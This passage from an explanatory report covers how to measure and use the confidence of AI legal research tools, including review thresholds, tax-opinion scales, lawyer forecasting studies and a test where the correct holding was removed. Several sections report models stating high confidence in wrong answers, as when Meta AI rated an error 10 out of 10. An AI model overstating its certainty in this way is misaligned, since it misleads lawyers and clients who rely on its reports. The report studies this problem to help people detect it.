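which simplifies to $p > t$. The penalty plays the part of $k$, and solving $k = t/(1-t)$ for $t$ gives $k/(1+k)$. A threshold of 90% goes with a penalty of 9, and a penalty of 100 with a threshold of about 99%. (For 75% the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

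Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, allow a separate payoff for each result: $\alpha$ for a right answer, $-\beta$ for a wrong one and $\gamma$ for abstaining. Answering then pays when

$$p > \frac{\beta+\gamma}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

In their main experiment, the prompt announced payoffs of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, so a model should answer only if it is at least 70% confident. A calibrated model that followed this rule would get at most 30% of its answers wrong. GPT-5 mini answered 56.4% of a set of questions about obscure facts and got 35.5% of those answers wrong. Stating the payoffs in the prompt evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will meet the threshold.

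The formulas also fail if the model's confidence is inflated. In the test of rating scales described earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 79% of the answers it rated at 100. If an error costs as much as 10 reviews, accepting those answers without review costs an average of $0.21 \times 10 = 2.1$ reviews per answer, about twice the cost of reviewing them all.

Reviews can fail too. If a review catches only a fraction $d$ of the errors, the first threshold becomes

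$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{dk}.$$

With $k = 10$ and a review that catches half of the errors, the threshold falls from 90% to 80% because the review is worth less. A citation check catches almost no omissions, so when the confidence refers to completeness, $d$ is close to zero and the check is not worth doing at any confidence level.

### Choosing a value for k

Demir knew of no empirical estimate of $k$ for legal research in October 2026 and used 1, 5 and 10 as illustrations. Demir tested ways of combining a language model with a cheaper model that assigns a probability to each option, with a penalty of $k$ points for a wrong citation and 1 for an unneeded review. At $k = 1$, the cheaper model alone did nearly as well as any other policy. At $k = 5$, a combination was best for every pair of models. At $k = 10$, the best policy for most pairs sent more than half of the items to a person, and wrong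 citations fell to about 2% or less. A strict threshold can therefore use up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to base a benchmark's penalty on real harm, because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. A lawyer can estimate the harm more easily for one client and one deadline. If reviewing the café memo costs $400 and losing the lease would cost the owner $40,000, then $k$ is 100 and the memo needs 99% confidence. If the formula uses the $5 certified letter instead of the review, $k$ is 8,000, so the owner should send the letter unless the lawyer is more than 99.98% sure that the email was enough.

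The person who bears the loss may not be the one who pays for the review. In the café case, the owner would lose the shop, but if the firm charges a fixed fee, it pays for the extra hour and may be tempted to choose a lower $k$ than the client would. Demir argues that the lawyer or firm, not the vendor, should choose $k$. That seems right, but a client with $40,000 at stake should also have a say.

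The threshold also depends on who is answering. Zong and colleagues imagine someone injured in an accident asking how long they have to file a claim. A friend who has only watched courtroom dramas should say "I don't know". A friend who recently filed a similar case in the same court might reasonably answer, particularly if the deadline is close and the injured person cannot afford a lawyer. A corporate lawyer who answers outside their field and jurisdiction may break professional rules. In this example, what happens if the question goes unanswered matters as much as the risk of a wrong answer, because an abstention that leaves someone with no advice does much more harm than one that sends the question to a colleague.

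### A memo is less certain than its parts

The threshold applies to whatever the client relies on, which is usually the whole memo. Suppose a correct answer needs nine elements, close to the average in Legal Research Bench, and the tool has a 95% chance of getting each one right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all nine are right is

$$0.95^9 \approx 0.63.$$

For the whole memo to reach 95%, each element needs

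$$0.95^{1/9} \approx 0.994,$$

or 99.4%. A threshold of 99% for the memo, as in the café example, would require about 99.9% for each element.

In practice errors tend to bunch together, as they seemed to on Legal Research Bench. If all the errors fell in the same memos, 95% of memos would be fully correct. If no memo ever had more than one error, only 55% would be. A reader who knows only that each element is at 95% therefore knows very little about the memo, and should ask for a separate figure for the whole. (Multiplying an agent's confidence over its steps is even less reliable, because a later step can repair an earlier mistake.)

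Checking some of the elements lowers the confidence required for the others. If a lawyer verifies six of the nine, 95% confidence in each of the remaining three gives about 86% for the whole memo, and 98.3% in each would bring the memo to 95%. It makes sense to check the elements with the lowest confidence, provided that they are in fact more likely to be wrong than the rest.

### The scale that tax lawyers use

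American tax advisers have graded their confidence in their opinions for decades. UNC Tax Summit's *Ethical Issues Tax Opinion Policies and Procedures* (2022) lists five levels: reasonable basis, substantial authority, more likely than not, should, and will. Clients request these opinions for reassurance, to satisfy a contract, or to defend themselves against penalties.

Only one confidence level, "more likely than not," has an official number. Under the federal regulation in eCFR's *Substantial understatement of income tax*, a position meets this standard if it has a greater than 50% likelihood of being upheld. Substantial authority is a lower standard, and reasonable basis is lower still. According to The Tax Adviser's *Tax return positions*, a 2026 guide for practitioners, substantial authority has no official percentage, and the figures people commonly attach to the terms are approximations.

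The law firm Wood publishes one such set in Wood LLP's *Why Tax Opinions Are Valuable*.

| Level | Legal meaning | Wood LLP's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable basis | Significantly higher than "not frivolous"; being merely arguable is not enough | About one in three |
| Substantial authority | Supporting authority is substantial compared with contrary authority | About 40% |
| More likely than not | Greater than 50% likelihood | Over 50% |
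| Should | Not directly tied to the tax code or regulations | About 60% |
| Will | Above any level that the preparer-penalty rules require | Nearly assured |

The definition of reasonable basis comes from the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), and the point about "should" comes from Smith's *Tax opinion confidence levels*. The percentages are conventions, and they vary between sources. Another article, Wood LLP's *Seven Reasons*, puts reasonable basis at 20% or 25% instead of one in three. According to a third, Wood LLP's *The Uneasy Topic of Tax Opinion*, practitioners and clients define the levels differently, and some clients may not realize the words refer to a standard.

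Still, the scale has features worth copying, such as tying the required level of confidence to the consequences. A tax return preparer generally needs substantial authority for a position to avoid a penalty of at least $1,000. A reasonable basis is enough if the return discloses the position, because disclosure makes an error easier for the tax authority to find. A position on a tax shelter must be more likely than not to be correct. In terms of the earlier formulas, Congress has chosen a higher threshold where it considers errors more harmful or harder to detect.

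The regulation also requires an adviser claiming substantial authority to weigh all the relevant authorities, including contrary ones, so an adviser who overlooks an adverse decision may claim a level of confidence that the law does not support. The adviser must ignore the chance that nobody will audit the return, which keeps the legal merits of a position separate from the chance that it will go unexamined.

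The scale is a poor substitute for probabilities because opposing positions on the same item can both have substantial authority. A client therefore can't tell from the label which side is more likely to win. A firm that wants to use similar words for AI output would have to assign a probability range to each word and then measure how often the answers in that range are right.

### What forecasters achieve

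A threshold of 90% or 99% may be too high for some claims to meet, particularly predictions about courts. The largest test so far, *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026), used 835,190 filings and orders from 102,721 civil cases in 12 US states. At each filing, the researchers' system estimated the chances of a win for the plaintiff, a loss and a settlement, using only what was already on record. A language model extracted information from each document, and a statistical model combined it with the results of similar earlier cases and the records of the judge and law firms. The researchers trained the system on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the rest.

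The outcome the system rated most probable was correct for 61% of the test documents, compared with 45% for always guessing settlement. Its forecasts above 90% were right 97% of the time for wins and 95% of the time for losses, but it made such forecasts for only about one document in twenty. Its forecasts toward the middle of the range were right about half of the time.

If one error is as bad as 10 reviews, someone could accept those confident forecasts but would have to examine nearly all of the others. If one error is as bad as 100 reviews, even the confident group as a whole falls short of the 99% accuracy needed. Property disputes like the café owner's, intellectual property cases and business cases were among the hardest to predict, while injury and other tort cases were the easiest.

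More information helped only to a limited extent. A simpler version of the system, given only basic facts such as the area of law and the types of parties, was right on 58% of documents. The full version was up to nine percentage points more accurate on easy and moderately difficult cases, but no more accurate on the hardest. After Lera and colleagues adjusted for harder cases lasting longer, forecasts did not become more certain as a case went on.

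Lera and colleagues regard these results as a lower bound on predictability, because the parties know things that never enter the record. A lawyer with the whole file could in principle predict outcomes better. Some of the outcomes are also mislabeled, since a settlement that appears on the docket only as a dismissal counts as a loss for the plaintiff.

The evidence suggests that lawyers' confidence often doesn't match their results. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked American litigators to choose a case headed for trial, state the minimum result they would count as a win, and estimate their chance of achieving it. They later obtained the outcomes for 481 cases. The average estimate was 64%, and about 57% of the lawyers met their goal. Civil lawyers who put their chances above 75% gave an average estimate of 80.7% and met their goal in 62.6%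 of cases. Lawyers who put their chances at 45% or less gave an average estimate of 27% and met their goal in 48% of cases.

Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were as overconfident as those with less experience. Asking lawyers to list reasons why they might fail did not lower their estimates, which averaged 64.3% with or without the exercise. 18 of the lawyers declined to name any reasons.

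After the cases ended, 66% of the lawyers said they had met their minimum goal, but a comparison with their original answers put the figure nine points lower. Lawyers who never write down their forecasts may therefore believe that they are well calibrated. One limitation of the study is that only 56% of those who made a forecast completed the follow-up, mostly because trials were postponed. The study is also at least 16 years old, though there is no obvious reason why lawyers would have become less confident since.

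A lawyer's confidence in winning is therefore too weak a benchmark for a legal tool. A forecast that a court will rule for the client must be accurate, but it shouldn't have to reach 90%, because many cases are close and no amount of checking will change that. Suppose a claim is worth $100,000, a trial costs $20,000 and the other side offers $50,000. A lawyer who believes the chance of winning is 80.7% values the trial at $60,700 and refuses. If the true chance is 62.6%, the trial is worth $42,600 and the client should have accepted. An honest forecast of 55% would have been good advice. The tool does need high confidence on points a lawyer can do something about, such as whether the citations are sound and whether the search missed a binding case.

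### Questions without a settled answer

All of these calculations assume that someone can eventually mark an answer right or wrong, which is often doubtful in law. Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, point out that nobody learns how the court would have ruled in a case that settled, or whether an appeal would have reversed a judgment that the loser accepted. The recorded outcome depends on choices that the parties made for reasons other than resolving the legal question.

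Steging and Zbiegień tested how much this matters with fair-trial cases from the European Court of Human Rights. A panel of seven judges, called a Chamber, decides most cases, and a Grand Chamber of 17 judges makes the final decision in a few. They trained the same kind of model with nine ways of treating the Chamber's decisions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, models that took the Chamber's decisions as correct scored 14 on later Chamber cases and −5 on Grand Chamber cases. Models trained only on Grand Chamber cases scored 0 and 19, respectively. Which method did better thus depended on whether the Chamber's or the Grand Chamber's decisions counted as the truth. The exact scores mean little because the test included only 34 Grand Chamber cases and results differed widely between training runs.

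Philosophers of law disagree about whether a true answer exists in such cases. Ronald Dworkin argued that even hard cases have a right answer, which a judge can find by interpreting the law properly. Critics reply that rules and precedents often leave more than one result open. Lera and colleagues could not settle the question with their data, since a case may be unpredictable either because the law leaves the result open or because the record lacks some fact.

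A firm can test calibration without resolving this debate, but it has to define what counts as right. For a forecast, it can use the ruling of a named court and exclude cases that settle. The results then apply only to disputes that reach a ruling, which are not a random sample of all disputes. To judge whether a conclusion is sound, the firm can use the majority view of several experts. If seven out of ten experts accept a conclusion, a confidence of 70% may accurately reflect their disagreement, but 70% agreement among experts does not mean a 70% chance in court.

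Unreliable marking also limits how strict a standard anyone can verify. Suppose a tool is right 99% of the time and the graders mark one answer in ten wrongly. The tool will appear to be right

$$0.99 \times 0.9 + 0.01 \times 0.1 \approx 89\%$$

of the time, and a firm that needed 99% would reject it. Test designers can avoid much of this by choosing questions on which lawyers agree, as the attorneys behind Legal Research Bench did. But good calibration on those questions is weak evidence about the disputed ones, where clients are more likely to want advice.

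### Whether calibration should be the main criterion

Hu and colleagues argue that developers should make calibration a primary target when they evaluate and train language models. One objection they address is that better models will solve the problem anyway. They reply that larger models were no better calibrated than smaller ones in a comparison of models up to 70 billion parameters. That comparison examined how errors build up as a model generates text, not the confidence it states to a user, so it is only indirect evidence for legal work.

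Another objection is that users want the single best answer and often prefer a confident one. Hu and colleagues reply that a system can use its uncertainty to decide when to search again or call a person, without showing that uncertainty to users. This reply is persuasive for law, where the office needs to know which memos to review even if the client never sees a confidence percentage.

Their reply leaves a practical difficulty unresolved. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* acknowledges that researchers have yet to agree on what confidence and correctness mean for open-ended text, and legal memos are open-ended. The paper recommends reporting calibration now for tasks with clear answers while work on the rest continues. The five claims in the table above are one way to turn a long memo into yes-or-no questions.

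Kalai and colleagues propose changing how existing tests are scored instead of adding a separate measure. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores higher than an equally capable one that admits doubt. They also note that a developer could easily eliminate false answers by building a system that answers a fixed list of questions and declines all others. Such a system would be nearly useless, so a low error rate cannot be the only criterion either.

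A buyer can use the cost formula to compare the three systems from the earlier example, each of which is right on 65 of 100 questions. If an error costs as much as five reviews, the threshold is 80%. The overconfident system has 50 answers above the threshold, 15 of them wrong, and the other 50 need review, so the total cost is $15 \times 5 + 50 = 125$ reviews. The system that always states 65% never reaches the threshold, so a person has to review all 100 answers. The system that separates its good answers from its bad ones has 60 above the threshold, 3 of them wrong, for a cost of $3 \times 5 + 40 = 55$ reviews. Calibration therefore saves the equivalent of 25 reviews, and discrimination saves another 45. These figures assume that the buyer counts a memo with a missing authority as wrong.

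## Testing a model's confidence on legal questions

A 90% threshold protects a client only if the tool is right at least 90% of the time when it reports that much confidence. To check this, an office can give the tool legal questions with known answers, record its confidence in each answer, and compare that confidence with how often the answers are correct. The result depends heavily on which questions the office chooses and how it grades the answers, so the office should settle both before running the tool.

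### Choosing the questions

Finished matters are a good source of test questions, because lawyers have already done the research and the questions resemble those the tool will face. The mix should roughly match the work clients bring, with extra questions from any area that would otherwise have only a handful. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) drew 5,000 decisions from each of the three levels of the US federal courts. They sampled at random within each year and, below the Supreme Court, within each circuit or state, which kept the sample balanced over time and place.

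Some test questions should have no correct authority. A real search may return only authorities that are similar but don't apply, and a test that always includes the right answer can't show whether the tool would detect this. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of them unknowable. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models had worse Brier scores than someone would get by guessing at random and admitting it.

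The test also needs questions that have an answer, because otherwise a tool that rejects every question would look careful. Dahl and colleagues asked four models when the Supreme Court had overruled cases that it has never overruled, and asked about dissents by judges who had not dissented. Llama 2 nearly always rejected these false premises, but often by stating that a real case or judge did not exist. It did worse than the other three models on ordinary questions about real cases.

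When the law is unsettled, the answer key should require a model to report the uncertainty. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) uses 60 scenarios about Indian contract law. One turned on whether a 2018 amendment applied to earlier contracts. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that it did not, then recalled that ruling in 2024. Meta AI treated the point as settled and rated its confidence at 10 out of 10.

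Testers should also ask some questions twice, with and without the relevant law in the prompt. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test on statutes, GPT-4o declined to answer 14.9% of questions when given no statutes and 13.4% when given all the ones it needed, so its abstentions evidently had little to do with whether it had the relevant law. Testers should accompany other questions with a plausible case that does not apply, because *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) found that legal models struggle to tell useful citations from misleading ones.

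Before running the tool, the office should divide the questions at random into two sets. It can use one set to choose a threshold or correct the confidence figures, and the other to check the result. A threshold will look better than it is if it is tested on the same questions used to choose it.

### Fixing the grading

For the café lease, the answer key might read: "The email is not enough, and the answer must cite the state supreme court's decision on certified mail." The grader can then mark the conclusion, citations and completeness separately, and compare each mark with the corresponding confidence figure.

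Without a key this specific, graders may disagree too much for the test results to be meaningful. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), examiners for the Thai bar graded the same 15 essay answers, and their agreement score was 0.36, where 1 is perfect. With so few answers, the true figure could be from about −0.1 to 0.7. The language models that graded the essays agreed with one another more than the examiners did, but that may be because they made the same mistakes.

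Software that grades answers by comparing their wording with a list of accepted answers sometimes marks correct answers wrong. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, had a person review 150 responses to general knowledge questions that software had graded this way. The reviewer judged 40 responses correct that the software had marked wrong. These errors make a model look more overconfident than it is.

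*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) concludes that language models cannot reliably grade legal reasoning on their own. But the grader for Legal Research Bench matched the attorneys about as well as they matched one another. It had a list of narrow criteria to check, which probably made grading easier. An office that uses a model to grade answers should have two lawyers independently grade a sample of the same answers and review every disagreement.

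### Four ways to obtain a confidence figure

| Source of the figure | How to obtain it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a probability | Nothing beyond ordinary access |
| Agreement across samples | Ask the same question several times and count how often the most common answer appears | Several times the cost, and a way to tell whether two answers mean the same thing |
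| Option probabilities | Read the probability the model gives each option | A fixed list of options, a provider that releases the probabilities, and usually labeled questions for correcting them |
| A second model | Have another model answer the question or judge the first answer | Another model, and a rule for disagreements |

Stated confidence is the only one of these that works with any product, but a model's stated confidences can contradict each other. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models about each of a question's four options separately, the confidences should have added up to 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. A lawyer can run the same check without an answer key by asking for the chance that the tenant wins and, in a new session,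 the chance that the landlord wins, then checking whether the two add up to 100%.

Option probabilities come from the model's raw scores for each possible next word or letter. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, read the scores for the options immediately after the word "Answer:" and converted them into probabilities with the formula

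$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}},$$

where $z_i$ is the score for option $i$. Raising $\tau$ brings the probabilities closer together, so it lowers the confidence of an overconfident model. They chose the $\tau$ that gave the lowest calibration error on 1,000 separate questions. The corrected probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence the models stated afterwards.

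Option probabilities work less well as a measure of confidence for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Michael and colleagues point out that a model that has just written "the answer should be C" will give C a high probability, however uncertain its earlier reasoning was. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than option probabilities did in four of seven comparisons using reasoning models.

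Reasoning also seems to make agreement across samples less reliable. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested up to eight samples per question and found that agreement was a weaker signal than stated confidence for the same amount of computation. Averaging the stated confidence over several samples helped, but outside mathematics most of the gain came from the first five. Samples can also agree on a mistake, just as repeated searches can all miss the same case.

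*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared these signals for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 hard science questions. Agreement had the highest correlation with correctness, at 0.31, but stated confidence worked better for deciding which answers to withhold. Fifty questions are too few to settle which is better, and according to the paper, none of the signals is reliable enough to use alone. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) adds that the method that appears best can change with how researchers compare them, even for the same answers. An office should therefore compare the methods on its own questions.

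A second model's confidence may add less than one would hope. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, one of them legal, and then tested whether they could. On factual questions, the models largely agreed on which were hard. When one model was confident and another was not, the difference barely predicted which would do better. A second model's answer can still be useful, as the largest test of missing legal authority shows.

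### A test with the right holding removed

Demir used CaseHOLD, a set of multiple-choice questions built from American court opinions. When judges cite a case, they often add its holding (the point of law the court decided) in parentheses. Each question gives a passage with that holding removed and offers the real holding along with four similar ones from other citations.

To test abstention, Demir added a sixth option, that none of the listed holdings was correct. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, which made the sixth option correct. The replacements resembled the holdings they replaced about as closely as CaseHOLD's own wrong options did.

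In one of these questions, a court cited *In re Bernal* and refused to introduce a remedy when the only reason to do so was that it looked better in hindsight. The real holding had been removed from the options, so the correct answer was "none". All six generative models (models that answer in text) instead chose a holding about claims and remedies that someone had not pursued in time. Of the four decision models (language models that return a probability for each option instead of writing text), three correctly chose "none".

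The wrong-pick rate is how often the model chose a holding when none was correct. The false-abstention rate is how often it chose "none" when there was a correct holding.

| Model | Type | Accuracy on the original questions | Wrong-pick rate | False-abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | Decision | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
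| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small 2603 | Generative | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Accuracy on the original questions poorly predicts what a model does when the authority is missing. Gemini 3.8 Flash and pplx-decider tied on accuracy, but pplx-decider picked a wrong holding 50% more often when the authority was missing. Jev was the most cautious model, but its caution led it to reject about one in four correct holdings.

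A decision model's user can change this balance by setting a threshold on the probability of "none". When Demir set pplx-decider's threshold to match Gemini's false-abstention rate of 4.2%, the model recognized 57.7% of the questions with no correct holding, compared with 62.2% for Gemini. So the decision models' advantage is mostly that they are adjustable and cheap, with pplx-decider costing about 1/55 as much as Gemini.

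The main test did not collect the generative models' stated confidence, but a pilot with GPT-6 Luna on 1,000 of the questions did. The model picked a holding on 60% of the questions that had no correct holding, and its confidence in those wrong picks averaged 0.91. Its expected calibration error was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models on the same questions.

GPT-6 Luna's confidence was still somewhat useful. When Demir counted every answer below 0.90 as an abstention, wrong picks fell to about the same level as with a decision model's veto. A lawyer would be badly misled by reading 0.91 as a 91% chance of being right, but could use the figure to decide which answers to check first. Finding the right cut-off requires questions with known answers.

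Demir also tried accepting an answer only when two models gave the same one. On the questions reserved for this comparison, Gemini alone cited a wrong holding 18.4% of the time. Requiring the same answer from pplx-decider cut this to 9.4% and added about 1% to model costs. But it also raised the share of questions sent to a person even though the correct holding was present, from 3.0% to 12.7%.

The lawyer would have to review more than 12.7% of the questions, because that figure leaves out the ones the models rightly flagged. About 31% of the questions had no correct holding, and the models gave wrong citations for at most 9.4 percentage points of that 31%. The lawyer would therefore have to review at least a third of all the questions.

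An office that cannot send client documents to an outside service could run a similar check on its own computers. Demir trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to copy Jev's probabilities on 10,000 questions. Training took about 90 minutes on one graphics card. Qwen3-8B's calibration error fell from 0.504 to 0.025, and its wrong-pick and false-abstention rates came close to Jev's, though it presumably copied Jev's mistakes as well.

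The generative models in this test were mostly cheap, and Demir ran them with little or no reasoning, so the strongest models at full reasoning effort might do much better. Demir also used only one prompt for each kind of model.

### What multiple choice cannot show about a memo

CaseHOLD gives the model the candidates, whereas the writer of a memo has to find them. A tool could therefore score perfectly and still never find the supreme court's decision in the café case. In practice, authority can also be missing because, as Demir notes, a case has been overruled, comes from the wrong jurisdiction or does not exist.

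Choosing the right option does not prove that a model knows the law behind it. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026) tested models on questions about Taiwanese statutes. When the prompt allowed Gemma to leave out the article number if it was unsure, the share of its answers that cited an article fell from 70.7% to 5.3%. Its accuracy barely changed, from 71.3% to 71.5%, so the citations seem to have added nothing to its accuracy. In a legal memo, however, readers need the citation to check the conclusion.

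A model may also recognize a published case. Given the citation and the five options but not the passage, Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the right holding 74.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Replacing the real case names and citations with invented ones lowered the models' accuracy by only 0.5 to 5.7 points, so they did not depend on recognizing the names or citations. They may still have seen the passages in training.

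Drafting is harder to test and seems harder to do. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* describes work on the Brazilian bar exam, in which candidates answer 80 multiple-choice questions and then draft a legal petition. Models did adequately on the multiple-choice part, but specialists found their drafts incomplete, incoherent or procedurally deficient. High accuracy and good calibration on multiple-choice questions are therefore evidence of how well a tool will check citations, but only weak evidence of how well it will write memos, which need the separate completeness check described earlier.

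### Comparing confidence with accuracy

Once the office has graded the answers, it can sort them into groups by confidence and plot each group's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated tool's points lie near the diagonal line where the two are equal, and points below the line show overconfidence. Suppose a test of 400 answers gives these results:

| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | 95% interval for accuracy |
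|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 164 | 82% | 76% to 87% |
| 80% | 120 | 84 | 70% | 61% to 78% |
| 60% | 50 | 29 | 58% | 43% to 72% |
| 40% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 31% to 69% |

The interval is the range of true accuracies that fit the result reasonably well. In the two larger groups, the whole interval is below the stated confidence, so the tool is overconfident there. The results for the two smaller groups are consistent with good calibration, but also with large errors. The true accuracy could be as low as 43% in the 60% group and as high as 69% in the 40% group.

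The office should then repeat the comparison for each area of law and each level of difficulty. In 2024, Dahl and colleagues found that calibration was worse on complex tasks and on decisions of lower courts, and that the calibration errors were always toward overconfidence. Their easier tasks asked for facts such as which court had decided a case, while one of the hardest asked whether two Supreme Court decisions agreed with each other. Of the four models they tested, GPT-4 gave the fewest false answers but had a calibration error of 0.190, compared with 0.057 for Google's PaLM 2. Those models are long out of date, so the figures are now only of historical interest.

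Newer models show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect when people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In the 2026 experiment by Michael and colleagues, models guessed how long a person would live and stated the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. In the hardest version, with a margin of one year, the models were overconfident, as described earlier. With a margin of 20 years, they were underconfident, stating 80.5% on average when the true probability was 92.0%.

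Michael and colleagues explain that models' confidence changes less with difficulty than their accuracy does, so the models are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. The effect was much weaker in reasoning models, whose overconfidence grew by about 1.7 points for every 10-point increase in difficulty, compared with 7.3 for the other models. The models were also overconfident on logic problems from the American law school admission test, which they answered correctly 58.6% of the time.

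The office should set the difficulty levels before testing the tool, for example by counting the authorities an answer needs or noting whether they conflict. If it labels questions as hard because the tool got them wrong, the tool will appear overconfident on hard questions even if it is perfectly calibrated.

The Indian contract test shows both the value and the limits of breaking results down by area. On established law, ChatGPT was right on 46 of 50 scenarios, Perplexity on 40 and Meta AI on 36. On ten scenarios about the 2018 amendment and related developments, they got 7, 6 and 5 right. Their average confidence was between 8.8 and 9.4 out of 10. Meta AI gave a confidence of at least 9 for all 19 of its errors across the test.

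John and colleagues suspect that the many older judgments outweighed the new statute, though they could not test this. But 7 correct answers out of 10 is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 35% to 93%, and Legal Research Bench found no special weakness on questions about changes in the law. Prompting the models to give a definitive verdict as a senior judge may also have raised their confidence.

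### How many answers a test needs

Suppose an office wants to show that a tool's high-confidence answers are wrong less than 5% of the time. If the true error rate is $e$ and the answers are independent, the chance that $n$ answers in a row are all right is $(1-e)^n$. To rule out an error rate of $e$ or more with 95% confidence, the office needs enough answers to bring this chance down to 5%:

$$(1-e)^n \leq 0.05, \quad\text{that is,}\quad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-e)}.$$

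For $e = 0.05$ this gives 58.4, so the office needs 59 answers without an error. For $e = 0.01$ it needs 299. Any wrong answer raises the number needed.

| Errors in the test | Answers needed to show an error rate below 5% | Answers needed to show an error rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 4 | 181 | 913 |

The smallest test takes the least work, but it often fails tools that meet the standard. A tool that is wrong 2% of the time easily meets the 5% standard, yet it has only a 30% chance of giving 59 right answers in a row. With 181 answers and up to four errors allowed, its chance of passing rises to about 70%. The office has to fix the number of answers and the permitted errors in advance, because a tool that can keep answering until it passes will pass too often.

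Only answers above the threshold count toward these totals. If a tool gives a fifth of its answers with more than 99% confidence, collecting 299 of them takes about 1,500 questions. In the experiments by Terven and colleagues, one filter with a threshold of 85% released only two answers from 2,000 questions. Both were right, but two answers are very little evidence that the filter is reliable.

Each question for Legal Research Bench took about four hours of attorney time, so even 299 questions would take about 1,200 hours. Few offices could spend that much time on a single area of law, so whether a model meets a 99% standard for whole memos will usually remain unproven. Testing for that standard is more realistic with citation checks, where published opinions can supply the answer key, as they did for CaseHOLD.

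Confidence is also harder to test when an outcome is rare. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) used 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights to set thresholds for predicting whether the court would find a violation. In only about 100 of these cases had the court found no violation. Saka, who works for a legal AI company, repeatedly split the cases at random into two halves, setting the thresholds on one and testing them on the other. For cases without a violation, accuracy fell below the promised level in 46% of the splits. Even with no errors in 25 such cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 11%.

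### Why a threshold may fail on other cases

A confidence threshold that works on one kind of question can fail badly on another. Terven and colleagues corrected a model's confidence figures using questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, then released only answers whose corrected confidence was above 65%. On new TriviaQA questions, 23.0% of the released answers were wrong, within the 35% that such a threshold allows. On NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions, 63.2% of the released answers were wrong. The grading software marked some correct answers as wrong in both sets, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

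The same confidence score can mean different things on different questions. A model may give equally fluent, familiar-sounding answers about a commercial lease and a rent-controlled apartment, with equally high scores, but be right much less often about the apartment. Training does not fully solve this. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), training a model to report its confidence more accurately cut its calibration error from 0.176 to 0.097 on questions like those in the training set, and from 0.305 to 0.182 on others.

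A change in how often each outcome occurs can also make a threshold unreliable. On 200 of Saka's cases, half of which were violations, Claude Opus 4.8 had a calibration error of 0.158 and GPT-5.5 had one of 0.205. Saka then put each model's ratings of the individual facts through formulas that assumed violations in 89.8% of cases, the rate in the court's published record. The error rose to 0.457 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.463 for GPT-5.5.

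Demir's results depend on a similar assumption, because Demir chose to remove the correct holding from 31% of the questions. When a correct holding was present, Gemini 3.8 Flash picked a wrong one about 10% of the time, and when there was none it did so 37.8% of the time. If 5% of an office's questions had no correct holding, Gemini would give a wrong citation on about

$$0.05 \times 0.378 + 0.95 \times 0.10 \approx 11\%$$

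of them. If half had none, the figure would be about 24%. A firm that often argues new points of law should expect more wrong citations than one that handles routine evictions, even with the same tool and the same threshold.

An office should therefore test again when it moves into a new area of law or when the vendor changes the model. A sample of 59 high-confidence answers from the new area is too small to prove that the old threshold still holds to within a percentage point, but ten errors among them would be enough to stop using that threshold.

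## Testing a research agent's confidence during a run and in its report

An office can test a legal tool one answer at a time, but a research agent may take fifty steps before it answers anything. If the agent reports its confidence only at the end, it will already have used its budget by the time a supervisor learns that the run was hopeless. The supervisor therefore needs confidence estimates that are accurate during the run. Anyone reading the agent's report also needs to know which claims to doubt.

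### Why a final figure comes too late

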